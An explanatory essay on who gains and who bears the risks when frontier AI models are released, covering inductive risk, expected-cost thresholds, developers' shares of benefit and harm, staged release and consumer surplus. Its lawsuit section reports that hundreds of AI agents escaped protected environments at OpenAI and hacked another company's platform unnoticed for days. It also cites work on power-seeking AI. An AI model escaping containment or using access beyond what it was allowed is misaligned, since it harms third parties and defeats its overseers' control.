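# Who gains when AI is released, and who pays when its dangers are missed

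## False alarms, misses and the claim about who pays for them

A company that has trained a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide whether to release it. Release means making the model available outside the company, to selected customers, to the public, or as downloadable weights, the files of numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. Tests before release can uncover many dangers but cannot rule out every one, so the company can make two kinds of mistake. It can hold back a model that would have done no serious harm, or release one that does serious harm.

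The decision to release a model belongs mostly to a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but it affects nearly everyone else. Critics say that these companies, their owners and their staff get the benefits of release while outsiders bear the dangers that the tests missed. An outsider is anyone who neither owns, works for nor directs a frontier developer, and many outsiders use AI every day. Defenders of faster release reply that outsiders also bear most of the harm from needless delay, because medicines arrive later and economies grow more slowly. Both claims could be true. How much weight each deserves depends partly on the size of the gains and harms and partly on the ethical question of who may impose risks on whom.

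### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a frontier developer has trained a model that finds security flaws in software much faster than human experts. Hospitals and banks could use it to repair their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. In testing, the model refuses most requests to attack a live system, but nobody at the company knows whether criminals will get past the refusals often enough to matter.

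A false alarm occurs when the company judges the model too dangerous to release but it would have been safe. The benefit is then lost or delayed, and flaws stay open for another year. A miss occurs when the company judges the model safe enough and a wave of break-ins then causes harm. The company's release threshold is the highest probability of serious harm at which it would still release the model. If it would release at a 1% chance of such a wave of break-ins but not at 2%, its threshold is somewhere between the two. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

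Incidence describes who ends up bearing a cost or receiving a benefit, regardless of who made the decision. The term comes from the study of taxes, where the shop that hands over a sales tax may not be the party that ends up poorer. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and does not enter the decision-maker's own accounts. If someone who bought the model uses it to steal patient records from a hospital that didn't, the hospital suffers a negative externality. A volunteer who uses the model to repair widely used free software creates a positive externality, because the repair protects millions of people while the model's developer earns only the price of one subscription.

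| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | The developer earns revenue. Users get a tool worth more to them than they pay for it. People who never touch it get safer software. | **Miss.** Victims of the break-ins lose money, records or medical care, whether or not they used the model. The developer keeps its early revenue but may lose customers and pay damages. |
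| **Held back** | **False alarm.** The developer loses sales. Would-be users go without the tool, and the public goes on relying on software with open flaws. A rival may gain. | The people whom criminals would have attacked are spared, mostly without knowing it. The developer gives up revenue and avoids the blame. |

Outsiders appear in all four cells. Both misses and false alarms hurt them, so a developer cannot work out which mistake to fear more just from knowing that a mistake hurts outsiders.

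### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science studied the same problem long before there were AI models to release. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, anyone who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we ask for much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

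In 1965, the philosopher Carl Hempel gave the name inductive risk to the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. He listed four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one, and rejecting a true one. He argued that no rule for accepting hypotheses makes sense until someone has put a value on each outcome. The table above adapts his list, replacing the hypothesis with a release decision.

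Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), applied the argument to laboratory research, using studies of whether dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. For a given test, a stricter standard of proof reduces false alarms but increases misses. Only a better test reduces both, and better tests are expensive. A two-year cancer study on 200 rats cost about $3 million. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential rat study in 1978, and other pathologists later re-examined the same slides of liver tissue twice, once at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency and once, in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote, and the state of Maine relaxed its rules on the basis of their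 reading. Douglas does not accuse them of bad faith. She argues that someone has to classify the doubtful slides, and that calling them all harmless produces more misses, while calling them all cancerous produces more false alarms.

Richard Jeffrey disputed this role for values in 1956, replying that scientists need neither accept nor reject hypotheses; they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had foreseen the reply and answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, sides with Jeffrey, arguing that analysts should estimate risks as accurately as they can, say how uncertain they are, and leave judgments about how bad each error would be to an open decision procedure. He also discusses the political worry that it is unclear what authority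 scientists have to make those judgments for everybody else. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

The two camps disagree less about AI releases than they appear to. Both agree that whoever decides whether to release an AI must weigh false alarms against misses. They disagree about whether the testers must do some of that weighing too. When the testers and the people who decide on release work for the same company, the worry about authority applies to either arrangement, because a private firm is then judging how much weight to give harms that will fall largely on people outside it.

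### Small benefits and possible catastrophes

In 1978, the environmental economist Talbot Page weighed false alarms against misses for environmental hazards, many of which, he noticed, pair a modest benefit with a possible catastrophe. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) quotes a passage in which Page reasoned that wrongly clearing a dangerous substance brings catastrophic results that far outweigh its benefits, whereas wrongly condemning a safe one loses only the modest benefits. He complained that standard statistical practice starts by presuming that a substance is harmless and guards mainly against the less harmful mistake, condemning a safe substance.

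Page's remedy was to minimise the expected cost of error. As the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* explains, this requires knowing the cost and probability of both a miss and a false alarm. Suppose a food colouring would bring $10 million of benefit over its life on the market, but there is a 1% chance that it causes cancer, in which case it would do $5 billion of harm. Leaving it on sale has an expected cost of $50 million (1% of $5 billion), while banning it has an expected cost of $9.9 million (99% of $10 million). The rule therefore favours a ban, even though the colouring is 99% likely to be harmless. Page concluded that for hazards of this kind a regulator should act on "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety rather than wait until harm is more likely than not.

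According to the National Academies volume, the conclusion holds only under three conditions. One error must do much more harm than the other, acting on a suspicion must not use up resources that would do more good elsewhere, and removing the suspected hazard must not create serious new ones. Food colourings and aerosol propellants fit these conditions well because people can easily do without them or switch to something safer. The software-repair model fits them badly, since its benefits may be large and withholding it leaves hospitals exposed to attackers who have found the same flaws by other means. Anyone who applies Page's reasoning to AI therefore has to argue that the possible harm is large even compared with benefits of that size, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is.

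Page also treated substances as either carcinogenic or not. Most real hazards are matters of degree, and the National Academies volume points out that small mistakes then matter less, because a limit set slightly too strict or too loose loses something on one side and gains nearly as much on the other. It adds that this may not hold for biotechnology or climate change. AI has features of both kinds of hazard. A developer can release a model gradually, first to a few customers and later to the public, and learn from what happens. But it cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, and even a limited release could cause a catastrophe.

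The rule ignores who pays, so a dollar lost by a hospital patient counts the same as a dollar lost by a shareholder. In *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, Page (1981) based his definition of unreasonable risk on economic efficiency but acknowledged that a complete definition would also have to include equity.

### The claim and the counterclaim

The claim about AI fills that gap with an accusation against frontier developers. They decide on release, and they get the revenue, the rise in share prices and the lead over rivals. If they have missed a danger, most of the harm falls on people who had no say and little or no share in the gains, including people in poorer countries and people not yet born. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore release too readily. Even one that released at the best moment for the world as a whole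 would be enriching itself by putting other people at risk.

Environmental lawyers know an older version of this claim. In a statement of it that Adelman quotes, too little regulation burdens people who are injured or killed, and their families, while too much burdens the regulated industry. If so, it is plainly fairer for industry to bear the uncertainty. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's distinction between producer risk and consumer risk rests on a similar division.

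Supporters of the counterclaim deny that the division is so clear. When an industry is barred from selling a safe product, it loses profit, but its customers also go without the product, and if that product is a medicine, some of them die. With a technology as widely useful as AI, they argue, most of the benefit goes to users and to people who gain indirectly from lower prices, better treatments and faster growth. The outsiders whom the critics want to protect would then bear most of the harm from excessive caution without noticing it, because nobody can identify the patients a withheld model would have saved.

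### Both complaints in court

In the autumn of 2026 each side took its grievance to court. On November 12 four American nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). The complaint's opening example suggests why they want more than a ban on release. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's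 online platform, and OpenAI did not discover this for days.

The complaint draws much of its force from the defendants' own words. It cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites a share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The charge about who gains is clearest in a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created".

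These statements are good evidence that the people in charge take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence about who would bear the losses. The worst outcome in the complaint is the death of everyone on Earth, including the defendants' shareholders and staff. A chief executive's guess at the probability of disaster also does not show how the losses from a smaller disaster would be divided.

Two months earlier, customers had sued over the opposite worry. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case that four subscribers to AI services filed on September 18, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Six days before, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety, and the heads of the other three developers had publicly agreed. The subscribers contend that this was an illegal agreement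 and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They are outsiders who say caution harms them, as the counterclaim would predict. Yet their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. He objects to who is deciding the pace at least as much as to the slowdown itself.

### Gains per head, gains in total, and who decides

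People arguing about fairness in AI often switch between comparing gains per person and comparing total gains. If a release created $100 billion of benefit, with $10 billion going to the developer's 5,000 owners and staff and $90 billion to 500 million users, each insider would gain $2 million on average and each user $180. A critic could correctly say that insiders gain far more per person, by a factor of about 11,000, and a defender could correctly say that nine-tenths of the benefit goes to outsiders. These figures are invented, but any product that a small firm sells to a large public can show the same pattern.

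The per-person comparison matters to people who care about inequality, or about whether each person who faces a risk gets a fair return for it. A user might reasonably refuse a small chance of ruin for $180 but accept it for $2 million. The totals matter to people asking whether releasing the model would make the world better off, or which group would lose the most in total if it were not released.

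Neither comparison settles who decides whether to release a model. According to the Associated Press, when the nonprofits sued in November, President Trump had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, though he had shown some openness to further guardrails, and Congress had stopped short of regulating them. That left the choice largely with the developers. In the invented case, directors who counted only their own side's gains and losses would weigh the $10 billion benefit of releasing the model against whatever part of the harm reached them through the courts, their customers or their own exposure to the danger.

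## How shares of benefit and harm change the decision to release

The critics' charge against frontier developers is an argument with four premises:

1. Developers receive a large share of the benefit when they release a safe model.
2. They bear a small share of the harm from a miss.
3. They bear most of the cost of a false alarm.
4. They decide whether to release.

Critics conclude that developers will release models while the probability of serious harm is still too high for society as a whole.

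### Which premises the argument needs

Premise 4 is essential, since a developer's incentives affect a release only if the developer has a say in it. The other three premises matter only in how they compare with each other. A developer's benefit share, b, is the fraction of a release's total benefit that the developer receives. Its harm share, h, is the fraction of the total harm from a missed danger that the developer bears. The conclusion requires b to be larger than h, but b can be small.

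Premise 3 is stronger than the critics need. A developer that would have received 5% of a safe model's benefit bears 5% of the loss from a false alarm, and outsiders bear the other 95%. Taken literally, premise 3 contradicts the counterclaim that outsiders bear most of the loss from needless delay. But critics can accept the counterclaim and keep their conclusion, because a developer with 5% of the benefit and 0.5% of the harm at stake will still be too willing to release.

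The argument also assumes that developers weigh only their own gains and losses, a premise missing from the list. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave an early statement of the problem for AI systems that might seek power in ways their makers did not intend. He argued that deploying such a system can be rational for a company and still be very bad in expectation for society, much as emitting carbon can be profitable for a firm that suffers little of the resulting damage. Besides profit, the attractions he lists include prestige, the thrill of discovery, the wish to cure diseases, and the wish to stop somebody else from getting there first.

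Carlsmith also lists reasons for a selfish developer to be careful. Unreliable products sell badly. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A large enough disaster would also hurt the decision-makers and their families, which makes the case different from climate change. All of these raise h. He doubts that fear for one's own life is enough restraint, because a single release may add little to the total danger and because many people have knowingly risked death for power, glory or a scientific discovery. But he treats the outcome as an open empirical question. Drug companies also race each other to market, and their safety standards have not collapsed, possibly because customers, regulators and courts keep them up.

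### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a new model has a probability p of being dangerous. If it is safe, releasing it brings the world a benefit B. If it is dangerous, releasing it does harm H, after subtracting any good it does along the way. Holding it back brings neither. The expected gain from release is (1 − p)B − pH, and society does better to release whenever this is above zero, which is when

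p/(1 − p) < B/H

The left-hand side is the odds of danger, so a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99. The inequality is Page's rule of minimising the expected cost of error, written as a limit on those odds.

A developer that counts only its own side gains bB if the model is safe and loses hH if it is dangerous. It therefore releases when

p/(1 − p) < (b/h) × (B/H)

The developer's limit is society's limit multiplied by b/h. If b is ten times h, the developer tolerates odds of danger ten times as high as society should. Only the ratio of the shares matters, because halving both halves the developer's gain and its loss together. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes a similar point about criminal trials. High stakes alone do not justify demanding strong proof, although people defend the demand that way, because high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions.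 If both harms grow by the same factor, the right standard of proof stays the same.

Like Rudner, Kaplow makes the amount of evidence required depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. When officials decide whether to permit future conduct, as with licences and merger approvals, he also considers how common harmful applicants are and how strongly the evidence points to harm.

By the same reasoning, a developer's shares affect how it responds to safety tests. Suppose one model in 200 at a certain level of ability is dangerous, and H is 100 times B. Society should hold a model back after any test result that is at least twice as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. A developer whose b is ten times its h would hold the model back only if the result were at least 20 times as common among dangerous models. Even if it ran every test honestly and believed the results, it could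 still find most evidence of danger too weak to act on.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures of $1 trillion for B and $100 trillion for H, the latter being roughly a year's output of the world economy. Society's limit on the odds is then 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. The table gives the release threshold for developers with different shares.

| Whose gains and losses count | Benefit share (b) | Harm share (h) | Gain if safe | Loss if dangerous | Release threshold |
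|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 100% | 100% | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 1.0% |
| Developer's only | 5% | 0.5% | $50 billion | $500 billion | 9.1% |
| Developer's only | 0.5% | 0.05% | $5 billion | $50 billion | 9.1% |
| Developer's only | 5% | 5% | $50 billion | $5 trillion | 1.0% |
| Developer's only | 2% | 10% | $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2% |

If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a developer that gets 5% of the benefit and bears 0.5% of the harm expects to gain about $22 billion by releasing it, while the expected loss to the world as a whole is about $4 trillion. A developer with a tenth of both shares would also release it. So evidence that AI companies keep only a small share of the value they create does not by itself answer the critics.

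When a selfish developer's share of the benefit equals its share of the harm, it makes the decision that is best for everyone. This holds however small the shares are.

The last row supports the opposing view, that a developer can be too cautious. If the chance of danger is 0.5%, releasing the model would bring the world an expected $495 billion, but a developer with 2% of the benefit and 10% of the harm would expect to lose $30 billion and would hold it back. This case is unlikely when the harm is this large, because the developer's share would be $10 trillion and no company has that much to lose. It is more likely with moderate harms, where a court can make a company pay for all the damage while users keep most of the benefit. The same developer might therefore be too cautious about ordinary harms and take too much risk with catastrophic ones.

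The shares also don't affect the decision when the danger is clearly low or high. Society and the developer with a 9% threshold would both release a model at a probability of 0.1% and both withhold it at 30%. They disagree between 1% and 9%, so the practical importance of the conflict depends on how many models fall in that range.

### When the decision-maker keeps the whole benefit

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a model close to this formula but more extreme. A single developer sells to many identical households and charges each the most it is willing to pay, so b is 100%. Using the AI may cause harm that spreads across the population. The developer either escapes this harm or suffers as much of it as one household does. In the second case, its limit on the harm is society's limit multiplied by the number of households plus one, so in a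 country of 100 million households it would sell almost anything people would buy. Real developers keep far less of the benefit, but they too may bear a very small part of a widespread harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues add a second source of boldness by assuming that developers are more optimistic about the dangers than the rest of society. In their model, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs would correct the developer's incentives if everyone agreed on the risks. It fails when the developer is optimistic, because a developer that expects no harm does not expect to pay the tax. In the example above, a developer with equal shares that took the odds of danger to be a tenth of their true level would release at true probabilities of danger up to 9%, as if its harm share were ten times too small. If developers are that optimistic, critics could drop premise 2 and still reach their conclusion,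 but Guerreiro and colleagues assume the optimism and do not measure it.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that uses AI in its own operations and chooses how widely to deploy it and how much to spend on protecting it from hackers. Wider deployment makes the company more productive but gives intruders more to damage. The company keeps all the productivity gain, while some of the losses from a breach fall on customers, business partners and others. If outsiders lose 50 cents for every dollar the company loses, the company's harm share is two-thirds.

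Choi illustrated the model with four industries. He used IBM's figures on the average cost of a data breach to rank the industries by how much their companies stand to lose, but he assumed the size of the losses that fall on outsiders. Deployment is an index that would equal 4 if breaches did no harm. The last column gives the best deployment level for a regulator who can limit deployment but cannot control security spending.

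| Industry | Company's share of breach losses | Deployment the company chooses | Best level for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 77% | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 67% | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 50% | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 40% | 1.00 | 0 |

Self-interest restrains these companies a good deal, since all four deploy well below 4. Yet a financial company that pays for half the damage still deploys about seven times as much AI as would be best, partly because it spends too little on security per unit of AI, which makes every unit more dangerous. By Choi's formula, a regulator who could also set security spending would allow about twice as much deployment, roughly 0.53. The figures are illustrations and do not estimate how much AI any industry uses. They show that a company choosing how much AI to deploy, and how carefully, can end up far from the best choice even when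 its shares of the benefit and harm differ only moderately.

### Releasing to some people first

Frontier developers can also release a model only to vetted customers, or to the general public without publishing its weights. Each step toward published weights changes both the benefit and the expected harm, so the developer faces several decisions, whereas the formula includes only one.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the expected harm from cybercrime across these options. Their example is a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divided that sum among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiplied the number of extra attacks from AI by the chance of success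 and the damage per success. For instance, they assumed that AI would add 16 million attempts a year to take over accounts through deceptive messages. If 12% succeed and each success costs $10,000, the extra harm is $19.2 billion a year.

The extra harm from all ten kinds adds up to about $68 billion a year if the public can use the model over the internet. Safety filters reduce this to $39 billion, restricting access to vetted customers reduces it to about $300 million, and using the model only inside the company reduces it to less than $10 million. Publishing the weights doubles the public-access figure to $136 billion.

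These numbers are much less certain than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose, rather than measured, the multiplier for each form of release, and they describe the multipliers as targets for future audits. They give two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a company network would succeed, one about seven times the other. About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from common, low-skill crime, and most of that would remain even if the model could not complete a single simulated network attack. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from low-skill crime, the public-access total would fall to about $31 billion. The only conclusion they state strongly is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year.

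Anterola and colleagues do not count benefits, so even exact harm figures would not show which option is best. By their central figures, extending access from vetted customers to the general public adds about $67.6 billion of expected harm a year. Society gains if the added benefit is larger than that. A developer that receives 5% of the benefit and bears 0.5% of the harm would widen access for any added benefit above $6.8 billion. If the added benefit were $30 billion, the developer would profit while the world lost more than it gained. The dispute would then be about who gets access, and both sides might agree that vetted customers should have it.

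### Waiting to learn more

The formula also leaves out the developer's option to wait and run more tests. Suppose that a year's delay reduces the benefit by 5%, and that a year of testing would catch half of all dangerous models without flagging any safe ones. Take a model with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, which is below society's threshold of 1%. Releasing it now brings the world an expected $495 billion, but testing it for a year first brings about $695 billion. The developer with 5% of the benefit and 0.5% of the harm expects $47 billion from immediate release and $46 billion from waiting, so it releases now.

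In this case everyone agrees that the model should probably be released, but the developer still releases it too early. With these numbers, society should wait whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%, but the developer waits only when it is above about 1%. Expressed as odds, the two limits again differ by a factor of b/h.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how an entire economy should adopt a new technology while learning whether it is dangerous. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may prove disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected lasting loss, which depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being stuck with the new technology, and the damage that would follow. As years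 pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, so sectors should switch gradually, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest.

In the paper's numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology could not switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, adoption should take almost 60. The faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of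 the benefit lies far in the future. Where the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

Acemoglu and Lensman then let private firms decide when to adopt the technology. Each firm keeps everything it produces but counts only the damage it suffers itself, so it adopts too early. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order. Flooding social media with AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so a sector that should adopt last might adopt first. Barring the most dangerous uses until a set date can correct the order, while a uniform tax on the technology can only slow everyone down.

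The 40 and 60 years depend heavily on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) assumes instead that use reveals the harms. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, he finds that this can justify spreading AI faster if society can reverse course. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. The disagreement is thus partly about the kind of release. Gans's reasoning has some force when the company can still withdraw the model, but much less when it has published the weights.

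Guerreiro and colleagues prefer a middle course, in which a regulator can require a trial with a limited number of users and then use the results to approve the AI or withdraw it. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, as a case of a company limiting access in order to learn. In their model, a selfish developer runs a trial only if it expects to suffer some of the harm, and even then it includes more people than would be best for society. If the model is right, Anthropic expected to bear substantial losses from a missed danger, gave some weight to other people's losses, or had commercial reasons that the model leaves out.

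### A rival who would release anyway

We have assumed so far that if a developer holds a model back, nobody gets it. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that a rival will release an equally capable model if the developer does not, and that the two models are either both safe or both dangerous. Holding the model back then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm and gives up only a tenth of the expected benefit, so society's threshold stays at 1%.

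The developer's own threshold rises. Holding back loses it all of its sales, but spares it only a tenth of its expected loss if it is exposed to the harm mainly through its owners and staff, who would be affected like everyone else. A developer with 5% of both the benefit and the harm, whose threshold used to match society's, would now release at probabilities up to 9%. It has a better reason to wait if it can be sued, because a company that has released nothing owes no damages.

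Competition also makes premise 3 more plausible. Without a rival, this developer's false alarm costs it $50 billion and society $1 trillion. With the rival, the developer still loses $50 billion, but the expected cost to society falls to $100 billion because users will probably get a similar model elsewhere.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative model of three competing companies. In the model, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for between 44% and 65% of the extra risk from racing, and the rest comes from harm that each company does not count.

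Having more developers raises the risk even when none of them is selfish. Carlsmith points out that the more groups can build powerful systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be overconfident or careless. Suppose any of five developers could release a model that has a 3% chance of being dangerous, and all five use society's threshold of 1%. If each independently has a one-in-five chance of mistakenly estimating the danger at below 1%, the chance that at least one of them releases the model is about 67%.

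## How much of AI's benefit its developers keep

In the autumn of 2026 two American economics writers argued about premise 1, the claim that developers receive a large share of the benefit when they release a safe model. Paul Krugman called AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" that does almost nothing for ordinary people. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that regular Americans already gain as consumers and as workers building data centres, though he granted that nobody knows how AI will affect incomes and wealth in the long run. Neither quantified the developers' share. The evidence on it comes from surveys, company accounts and share prices, which measure different things.

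### Where the value of a model goes

Suppose an accounting firm pays a developer $1,000 a month for a model that saves it $5,000 of staff time. The developer pays $700 of this to a cloud company to run the model. Of that $700, $400 covers the resources used (chips, buildings and electricity), and the other $300 is profit for the cloud company and its chip suppliers. The developer has $300 left to pay its researchers and reward its shareholders. The total benefit is $4,600 (the $5,000 saving minus the $400 of resources), so the developer's share is about 6.5%.

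The accounting firm first gets the other $4,000 but may not keep it. If its competitors buy the same model, they will cut their fees to win business, and clients will get most of the saving. If the firm lays off an employee who then finds only a worse job, that employee's loss has to be subtracted from the outsiders' total.

Adding the value of the staff's and investors' shares to the developer's future profits would count the same profits twice, because a share is a claim on those profits and its value is already an estimate of them.

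### An estimate from the history of innovation

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had captured about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations, which is the best-known figure for how much they keep. He studied how prices and profits moved as productivity rose in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Prices fell nearly as far as costs, so most of the gain went to customers. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and he judged that imitators then reduced this profit by about 20% a year.

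An innovator who captures 7% of the gain in the first year keeps only 2.2% overall if its profit shrinks by 20% a year while the savings continue. Suppose an innovation saves the economy $100 a year indefinitely. The innovator makes $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. Discounted at 9% a year, the savings are worth about $1,200 today and the innovator's profits about $26. The innovator's share depends heavily on how fast the profit shrinks. If it shrank by 5% a year instead of 20%, the innovator would keep 4.5%. If the innovator also started with 30% of the gain, it would keep 19%.

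Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy and half a century, including countless small improvements that nobody owned. A company may keep far more if rivals cannot copy its product. He also measured profits, so his estimate leaves out what innovative companies paid their staff. That omission is serious for AI because the industry pays its engineers in shares worth millions.

### What users say AI is worth to them

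Consumer surplus is the most users would have been willing to pay for a product, minus what they did pay. It can be large for AI chatbots because most people use them for free. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated this surplus by surveying American users of AI tools, about 1,500 in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026. The survey asked each respondent whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and all similar tools for a month in return for one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

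The proportion of people who refuse at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access. This was $98 in 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the March figure by twelve months and 115 million users gave a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the estimate, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, but the number of users grew.

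A minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the estimated total. The median user in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be $16 billion. About 12% of people refuse even $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. The average is still the right basis for a total, because enthusiasts' gains are real. But the estimate could be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and someone who turns down an imaginary $500 might accept real money. It could also be too low, because it counts nobody's value above $500 and people might want more to give up AI for a year than for twelve separate months.

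The surveys leave out users in other countries, harms to third parties, and most of what businesses gain. These gains are hard to find in national statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on overall productivity has so far been small.

### Users' gains beside developers' revenue

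Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while four leading companies earned about $7 billion from it in the United States, according to an article by Collis and Brynjolfsson quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a figure of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue. In July of that year, American users' surplus was running at about eight times that amount, so revenue was at most 11% of revenue and surplus combined.

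The $14.2 billion is a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in mid-2025, and it is a poor guide to 2026. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that Anthropic gets about 20% of its revenue from consumers. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the 20% share still holds, Anthropic's consumer revenue was running at $13.6 billion a year, nearly as much as Gartner had forecast for all the big providers. Users probably still gain several times what they pay, but the gap is probably narrower than a comparison of 2026 surplus with 2025 revenue suggests.

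Revenue overstates what developers keep. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Investors covered the difference. More than half of the spending went on research. The company paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than its revenue, mostly for research and for the costs of running its products, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI财务数据*.

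Anthropic came closer to breaking even. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to share-offering documents cited by Lévesque (2026) in *Public Good or Private Gain?*. It made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, when sales also grew more slowly, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its commitments to buy computing power had reached $895 billion, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless calls the company profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

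Both developers had so far made operating losses, so by that measure they had kept none of AI's benefit. However, some of Anthropic's spending went back to its owners, because Amazon and Google hold large stakes in it and also sell it computing power. A company that is spending heavily on future models can also lose money for years and still make its shareholders very rich.

### What the stock market thinks the future profits are worth

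Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company had priced them at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, which rose to about $93.5 billion when the underwriters bought more shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing the company at $1.27 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). A day later they had fallen to about $85, and the company was worth around $1.1 trillion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*).

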